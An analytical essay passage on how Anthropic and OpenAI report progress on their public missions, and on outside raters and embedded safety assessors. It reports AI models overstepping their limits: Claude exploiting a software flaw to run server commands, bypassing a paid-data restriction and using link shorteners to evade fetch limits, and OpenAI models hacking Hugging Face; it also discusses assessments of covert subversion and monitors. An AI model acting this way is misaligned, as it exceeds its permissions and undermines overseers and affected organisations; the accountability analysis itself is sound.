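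The protein binders show how a company can support a claim in a foreword. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) probably describes the same work. An internal research model designed binders for scorpion toxins from one prompt and four follow-ups. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then tested 211 of the designs in the laboratory, and Anthropic published a technical report. A biologist can check much of this. If every figure in the benefit report led to a document like this, readers would have to take far less on trust.

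Anthropic publishes much of its bad news outside its mission reports. On 9 October 2026, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

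Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It found that these cases had minimal effects and considers them much less severe than the cyberattacks it disclosed in July and September. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment. Such incidents bear directly on the first pillar. Listing each year's disclosed incidents under that pillar, next to the successes, would be the simplest way to connect the two kinds of document.

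### The report against Delaware's four elements

Section 366 requires objectives, standards, facts and an assessment, which the imaginary Brightwater supplied in about 120 words. Anthropic's report goes well beyond that. Its objectives are too ambitious to meet through a year of ordinary growth, which was enough for Brightwater. It also assesses each pillar separately, while Brightwater gave its whole assessment in one sentence.

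Standards are the hardest element to satisfy. The pillars' one-sentence definitions cannot serve as standards because they contain no quantity or date. Anthropic could test whether everyone shares in AI's benefits by comparing use between countries, counting people on its free plan, or measuring what pupils learn in poor schools. One of these measures might improve while the others got worse.

A reader should therefore ask which standard each figure is reported under, and whether the board adopted that standard before seeing the figure. The time saved on the Ebola report would look the same whether Anthropic had tracked health agencies' time savings all year or had searched for a success story in September.

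The fourth and fifth pillars cover humanity at large, but Delaware's rule about people the company materially affects also points to more specific groups, such as workers whose employers replace them with Claude and the organisations whose systems Claude entered during tests.

Daniela Amodei now promises that Anthropic will publish a report every year, which is more often and more public than the law requires. The earliest charter that Willison (2026) quotes dates from 2021, so the company should already have given its stockholders at least two statements, which it was free to keep private. The promise of annual public reports would be firmer in the charter, where section 366(c) allows such terms, because a later board could drop a promise made in a foreword without anyone else's approval.

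The Long-Term Benefit Trust closes the report with two pages of commentary. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee. The trustees do not profit from a flattering report, but they are commenting partly on their own choice of directors.

A commentary is also weaker than assurance, in which an independent party examines the evidence for particular claims and states whether they are true. Trustees can add most by disagreeing with management. If they think Anthropic has made less progress on a pillar than management reported, they can tell readers so, which a company is unlikely to do itself.

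### Freedom to choose the measures

The experts Ortutay interviewed for the Associated Press in November criticised Anthropic's freedom to choose its own measures. They were discussing the company's governance as a whole, but the criticism fits the pillars well, since the law did not require anyone outside the company to approve them. A labour union might have asked for a pillar on jobs, and an environmental group for one on energy.

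Companies will always have some leeway in choosing what to report, but it does less damage if they can use it only once. Anthropic's second report will therefore be more revealing than its first. Readers will have reason to trust the rest of the report if it includes new figures on births in Burkina Faso, even disappointing ones. But if Anthropic replaces this year's examples with new successes from other countries, that will confirm the critics' objections.

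Sarah Kreps of Cornell raised a different worry, about competition. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more careful about dangerous questions, but open-source Chinese models may answer anything, and Kreps wondered whether the American companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails". Each company could address this in its benefit report by listing every safeguard it relaxed during the year and explaining why. Some of the reasons would be good, since a filter that blocks many harmless questions also does harm. But if the list grew each time a rival gained customers, that would suggest that competition was weakening the safeguards.

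Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, doubts that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission beyond a certain point. He expects more from the stock market listing. He said that many people will now question the company, and that it will want to answer them to build trust with investors and comply with securities law. This is plausible for anything that might move the share price, such as a safety failure that drives away customers. Investors have much less reason to ask about births in Burkina Faso. The listed PBCs that Ortutay mentions, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are also far smaller than Anthropic, so they offer little evidence of how a listing will affect it.

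### The MisAnthropic Statement

Harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The Center led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*).

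The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, leaders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building it faster. A few run AI companies. This range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the view of one faction. But people who disagree so deeply about AI probably also disagree about what a safe AI company would do. The statement gives no criterion for one, so Anthropic could not show that it had met the signatories' standard.

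Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, but the charge that it did so "quietly" is a stretch, because it published the policy that dropped them. The best evidence for the charge of self-serving lobbying is the draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft put into legislative language proposals the company had advocated for months, and that only a small number of congressional offices received it. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had addressed particular concerns but missed the central one. By circulating the draft, Anthropic was telling Congress what it wanted. However, Anthropic also argued for a stronger SB 53, which it would probably not have done if it wanted only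 convenient laws.

The charge of safety branding applies directly to Anthropic's benefit report, which the company published weeks before offering its shares to the public. The timing is suspicious, but an honest company would have just as much reason to choose it, since investors should know a company's public purpose before they buy.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that a company that does so must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force the choice. He also finds Anthropic's leaders evasive. Soares writes that when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei in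 September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

Amodei's call that month for a coordinated slowdown was at least an attempt to change the circumstances. The complaint about evasiveness is harder to answer. Anthropic could answer it in its benefit report by stating how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, as a range if necessary.

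### Amodei's reply

Amodei had already answered similar charges in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which Mowshowitz summarises. Calvin had listed nine causes for concern from the past year, including the draft bill, the weaker safety commitments, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' cyberattacks on a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", though Anthropic later walked the letter back.

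Amodei regards the spending on chips, computing power and research as ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, but argued that its commercially costly choices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list. He also acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those choices. The last column below lists some possible motives, which are conjecture.

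| Choice | Cost to Anthropic | Why it might pay anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Political risk while AI regulation was unpopular | The law binds rivals too |
| Strict filters against biological weapons | Customers lose some harmless answers | Lower risk of a ruinous lawsuit |
| Delaying its Mythos model | Lost sales | Less risk of a damaging misuse scandal |
| Refusing the Department of War's terms | A lost contract and the supply-chain designation | Goodwill among staff and some customers |
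| Supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China | Lost customers | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Pledging 5% of its shares | About $75 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion | Good publicity before a listing, and the company controls the fund |

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a great deal by making these choices and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, though he suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's safety work is not only publicity, because a company that wanted only publicity would have looked for gestures that required less sacrifice and probably would not have started a fight with the US military.

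Anthropic could make the argument much stronger by estimating what each choice cost. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. At that level, a hypothetical eight-week delay in releasing a model that lost the company a tenth of its sales over that period would cost roughly $1 billion. Even rough estimates would let readers see whether the company still accepts such losses now that it has public stockholders, which is the test that Kreps proposed.

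However, costly choices don't show that a company is safe. The statement's signatories and Amodei mostly agree about what Anthropic has done, but differ on what to compare it with. The signatories object to any company racing to build self-improving AI, however much it spends on precautions. Amodei compares Anthropic with less careful companies at the frontier, and argues for a "race to the top", in which a leading developer raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices are feasible. He thinks this works far better if that developer is at the frontier.

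That theory predicts that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes bringing in four outside groups, including METR, which had just finished its assessment of Anthropic. This may be an example of the race to the top. It may also have been a response to the Hugging Face hack, after which OpenAI needed to win back trust regardless of what Anthropic did.

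### OpenAI's promise to California

One sentence in paragraph 17 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) commits its PBC to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The Delaware attorney general secured the same commitment. The California agreement does not specify indicators, a length or an outside check for these reports, and no fine applies if a report is late.

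A company that only lists its activities has not "demonstrated" progress. But the word is also convenient, because it presupposes that there is progress to demonstrate. A company that had gone backwards in some year would have to decide whether paragraph 17 required it to report that.

OpenAI also has to decide what counts as progress. Under the agreement, the PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, an older document whose principles it will use to carry out the mission. But in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) says its work is guided by five core principles, starting with "democratization". The company could reasonably measure itself against either document, but it should choose one before it sees the results.

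Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the PBC at least four times a year. OpenAI must help to set the agenda in advance and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. An official can therefore ask why a figure has fallen and ask again three months later, which no reader of a published report can do. The public learns nothing from these meetings because neither side has to publish what they discussed. The meetings may also have become more guarded since November, when the office sued OpenAI.

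The duty is much harder to escape than a promise in a foreword, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about it. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain major changes, such as a sale of the company or a new mission, but the agreement does not extend this power to the annual report.

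OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, so its first report was due around 28 October 2026 if "annually" means within twelve months. On that reading, the report was more than five weeks late by 6 December. OpenAI could argue that one report in each calendar year is enough, which would give it until 31 December. OpenAI's account of the embedded assessments is useful, but it covers only safety, and OpenAI does not present it as the mission report. OpenAI Group is a Delaware PBC, so it must also give its stockholders a separate statement under section 366 by October 2027.

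### Eight topics for the first report

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first report. There is no report to assess, so the table shows how much the public already knows about each topic.

| Topic | What is public so far |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | Nothing; the contract that defines them is unpublished |
| How the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays of models |
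| What resources the committee has | No sign of dedicated staff |
| How it learned of safety incidents | Little, though OpenAI says it is overseeing the Hugging Face investigation |
| How directors manage their duties to two boards | They must attend yearly training |
| How OpenAI would carry out its "stop-and-assist" promise | The promise is still in the Charter, without a plan |
| Whether a stock market listing would weaken the nonprofit's control | No confirmation either way |
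| How the PBC decides which directors are independent | The board makes the decision, by an unpublished standard |

"Stop-and-assist" is the most unusual of these, and an ordinary company would not promise it. OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. If OpenAI still stands by this promise, its mission report could state what evidence would trigger it and who would decide.

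The coalition also asked for specific numbers on the committee's resources, so that readers can follow them from year to year. This is sensible, because "We support the committee with staff and technology" could describe one part-time assistant or a team of thirty.

The coalition's audit of the restructuring agreements shows how little outsiders know. It checked twenty commitments and could rate OpenAI fully compliant on only five. It rated eight "presumed compliant", mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. For another five, it either had doubts about compliance or could not tell. The remaining two, the annual report and a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, were not yet due. On this evidence, a first report should mainly provide the facts needed to confirm whether OpenAI is meeting the commitments that outsiders can only presume it is meeting.

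All eight topics concern governance, however. OpenAI could cover them all thoroughly without telling readers whether ChatGPT helps pupils learn or whether AI's gains reach poor countries. The coalition's priorities are understandable, because it regards the nonprofit's control as the public's main protection, and OpenAI needs little encouragement to describe its products' benefits. The coalition expects the report to feature the foundation's grants prominently, and asks OpenAI to justify their size and speed. But a report on whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" also needs evidence about the benefits, of the kind that trials and comparison groups provide.

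### The critics' report card

A year after the restructuring, without waiting for OpenAI's own account, other critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that grades the company on its legal duties and its promises to California. It opens with the view that nobody could ever have expected this structure to put the mission ahead of profit, and that OpenAI's first year has "proven the point", so it is best read as a case against the company.

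The critics conclude that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The critics also cite evidence of financial conflicts of interest, much of it from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

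This is the strongest part of the document because it relies on court records and names specific deals. A shared interest doesn't prove that a contract was bad for OpenAI, but a company with a public mission should explain how it handled the conflict. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's governance, including the two delayed models, came out in a trial.

The critics are less reliable on safety. They conclude that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". The first claim rests on the wording of a tax filing, but the restructuring did not change the mission in the nonprofit's certificate. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rates the company compliant on this point. The critics count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved "over roughly two years", so at least one must have been dissolved before the restructuring, which happened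 only a year ago.

The critics also complain that the nonprofit waited until the last minute to appoint Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on its board. It appointed him on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano has a background in AI safety, and the critics wanted fewer shared directors. They may still be right that the uproar over the Hugging Face hack prompted the choice.

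OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card directly, but it could cite its conduct since the hack in its defence. It announced new safeguards and slower training in August, and disclosed several other safety incidents the following month. It also wrote to California's governor in favour of a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. A mission report would be the natural place for the company to present its evidence. Without one, the public's only annual assessment comes from OpenAI's opponents.

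### Who measures, who reads and who can object

The two companies' arrangements differ less in who chooses the measures than in who can complain about them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Section 366, plus a voluntary promise to publish every year | Agreements with two attorneys general, plus section 366 |
| Who sets the measures | The company | The company, though officials can press for others |
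| Who reads the report | Stockholders and the public | The public, once a report exists; California officials also receive information privately |
| Who can object with legal force | Stockholders with a large enough stake; trustees, by replacing directors they elect | California's attorney general, in court; the nonprofit, by replacing the PBC's directors; stockholders with a large enough stake |
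| First public report | October 2026 | None found by 6 December 2026 |

OpenAI has the stronger duty on paper. Its promise has an outside enforcer with lawyers, regular meetings and no financial interest in the company. An Anthropic stockholder who sues over the public benefit may be reluctant to win a case that would lower the share price. The people the companies exist to benefit have no formal right to object in either system. A translator who loses work to Claude or ChatGPT can write to an attorney general or a trustee, neither of whom is required to act.

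So far Anthropic, which has the weaker duty to report, has published a report, and OpenAI has not. This may be because Anthropic wanted to publish and OpenAI did not, in which case the law made little difference to either company. The attorney general can still change that by asking the court to order a report, or by using the quarterly meetings to insist on one with fixed measures. If the office lets the first deadline pass without objecting, OpenAI will have learned that it can treat paragraph 17 as optional.

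## Independent checks on what companies report

Most readers cannot question a company as California's attorney general can, so they depend on others to check its claims. Some rate companies from public documents, some review a company's report on itself, and a few now work inside the company with its staff and systems. Greater access lets them find out more, but it also gives the company more say over who does the checking and what they may publish.

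### Scoring promises from public documents

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but it set up no way to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the 16 companies that signed had kept the commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and so had 480 decisions to make across the 16 companies.

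The commitment on model weights, for instance, includes a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak them. To score the imaginary Brightwater on this indicator, the researchers would have taken these steps:

1. Collect what Brightwater had published about its models and policies by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
2. Run an AI search tool to find anything they had missed, and check the pages it returned.
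3. Decide whether these documents showed that Brightwater had such a programme.
4. Award 1 if they did and 0 if they did not, and record the evidence.

If all 30 indicators count equally, this one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of Brightwater's overall score and a third of its score for weight security, which has three indicators.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those zeros are less alarming because some of the companies that made these promises largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard.

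In one commitment, which concerned public benefit more than safety, the companies promised to support work on "society's greatest challenges", such as detecting cancer early and limiting climate change. The indicators for it measure inputs, namely whether a company supports research, education and public understanding. A company could earn the same point for a small grant as for a billion-dollar programme, whether or not the work helped anyone.

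### What a zero means

A company may score zero because it has no insider programme, has one but hasn't disclosed it, or published documents too vague to count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a security team may have good reasons to keep its methods secret. They reply that the companies made these promises publicly and say they favour transparency. Each company also controls its own score, since it decides what to publish, and most could probably reveal a little more without weakening security.

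Penalising silence can also make silence more informative. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have a good insider programme. If ratings lead 40 of them to publish evidence of it, only 10 of the 60 silent companies have a good programme, and a reader can reasonably suspect the silent ones. But if security teams object and only 5 publish, 45 of the 95 silent companies have a good programme, and the reader learns almost nothing from silence. Penalising silence therefore works well for matters that companies can discuss freely, such as whether they pay outsiders to report flaws, but badly for security, where the scores were lowest.

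Raters could also publish a range of possible scores, to distinguish indicators a company fails from those it doesn't report on. Suppose Brightwater's documents show that it meets 16 indicators and fails 5, and don't mention the other 9. Its true score lies between 16 out of 30 (53%) and 25 out of 30 (83%). Under yes-or-no scoring it gets 53%, the same as a company that has openly failed 14. The range would show readers how much of the low score came from missing information, and Brightwater could still narrow it by disclosing more.

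### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what companies promise, not what they do. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

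Nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. Competitors have already made each of these promises, so it is hard to call them unrealistic.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where copying would raise the median from 20% to 75%. Copying should also be easiest there, because risk officers and internal auditors are long-established roles. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to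 measure them, and several judged risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

Giving a company a low score for what it leaves out is fairer here than in the White House study, because a framework is meant to tell outsiders what the company will do. But the scores don't show whether a company has broken a detailed promise or done more than a vague one requires. They date from December 2025, and companies have revised several frameworks since.

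### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The latest edition, from July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers public evidence and sends the companies a survey in which they can supply unpublished facts. Seven experts read the evidence and grade each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

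Company structure was one of the indicators in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet described Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation at length, listed Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies, and recorded that xAI had given up its benefit status. It gave no scores. An expert reads such a sheet alongside the other evidence on governance and gives one grade for the whole domain. The expert can therefore spot a loophole in an impressive structure, which a yes-or-no indicator would not capture, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much any one fact counted towards a grade.

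The Future of Life Institute's July grades for the five American companies were:

| | Overall | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers how they would keep control of highly advanced AI. This suggests that a company can be open about a problem it hasn't solved, so ratings that reward disclosure alone may mislead.

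Small changes in letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3. If the six domains count equally, a single reviewer raising one domain by a full letter would have added 1/7 × 1/6 ≈ 0.024, about enough to restore the C+. The gap between OpenAI and xAI, at 1.63, is far too large to explain this way.

Some of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Experts without opinions on AI safety would be hard to find, but the institute could publish the seven grades without names so readers could see whether the panel agreed.

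Outside raters are good at comparing versions of a public document. The panel noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and complained of a "moving goalpost". Raters are much worse at discovering what a company has not written down. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect the hack.

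### Reviewing a company's own risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Its review of the section on misaligned models, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't easily discover evidence that the company left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

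A company's right to block publication is still a problem. Suppose Brightwater commissions ten reviews and blocks the three critical ones. The seven that appear may all be honest, but together they give a false picture. If reviewers announce each review when they start it, readers will at least notice when one never appears.

METR knew much more when it reviewed the section on automated research, because it had just finished its own assessment of the subject, with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress.

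Part of the disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the central estimate was just below two and was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

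Anthropic also has to decide how to apply a threshold to an uncertain estimate. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance, though probably not enough to ignore it. An early warning comes rather late if it is issued only once the danger is more likely than not. Anthropic could avoid the argument next time by deciding in advance what probability of having crossed the threshold, perhaps 20%, will count as crossing it.

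METR could not have made this criticism without access to the private report. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore interpret it differently if they could see it.

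### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, an outsider with access only to the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover everyone who uses it.

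In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. In November OpenAI named four groups, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will do.

| Assessor | Subject | Access or method |
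|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; later, a test of monitors | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
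| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Selected tests, transcripts and a handful of models |

OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

### Access and scope

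In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is a good rule because a refusal can itself be informative.

Assessors' contact with employees is also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to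 other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI. Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Publishing the part of the contract that defines the scope would probably settle the dispute.

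A narrow assessment can find a problem but can't rule one out. One claim Apollo is supposed to assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A single transcript of such an attempt would disprove the claim, but good behaviour in one part of one model's training would do little to support it. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits on Apollo's access might leave it without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

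### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, or approach the committee directly. Being able to bypass management is valuable, provided that the committee has the time and staff to respond.

The same committee received a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed. They write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that this weakens work with outside assessors. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The letter gives only the dismissed employees' side. But assessors depend on candid employees, so fear would damage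 the assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

Money is the most familiar source of conflict. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the individuals who take part. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to tell the public whether the run was sound.

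Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably exclude many of these people. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That seems too strong, since METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own threshold seven weeks later. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

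### The right to publish

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, and it is tolerable as long as Apollo can get the logs.

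Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Only the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. This is the most serious restriction in the programme, because the Hugging Face hack involved models that OpenAI was testing internally. Even an accurate public report could therefore omit the next incident of that kind.

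*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning. A fixed limit would keep either kind of delay from going on too long.

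### Anthropic's plans

Amodei's pledge covers more than any of the OpenAI pilots. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are supposed to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expect later work to have more access.

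METR's study of automated research is the closest thing to a trial of these plans. It addressed a question about the whole company, whereas each of OpenAI's assessors examines only part of the development process. But OpenAI has brought in four groups with different methods, so a problem is less likely to be missed because one assessor is friendly to the company. The results can't be compared until OpenAI's assessors publish theirs.

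Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. But unlike a bank, Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who checks them under their programmes, narrow the checkers' remit or end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, neither of which guarantees that a claim is correct. For limited assurance, they mainly ask questions and look for inconsistent figures, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and state that the claim is correct in all material respects.

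An auditor could give reasonable assurance on some claims in a benefit report with fairly little work, though other claims would be much harder. For example, Anthropic reports 629 patched flaws in open-source software. If an auditor picked 59 of them at random and confirmed that every one was real and patched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 629 were false, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

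| Claim | Assurance it could bear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers have patched 629 open-source flaws | Reasonable | An auditor can check a random sample |
| An automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 contests | Reasonable | An auditor can replay the contests if the company kept records |
| Defenders found more than 33,000 serious flaws | Limited at present | Much of the evidence comes from partners' survey answers |
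| Claude led 26% of research and development | Reasonable for the calculation, limited for the result | Graders may disagree about what counts as leading |
| Severe risk is low | Neither, as a fact | It is a forecast, though experts can judge the reasoning |
| The company benefits humanity in the long term | Neither | Nobody has agreed a standard for it |

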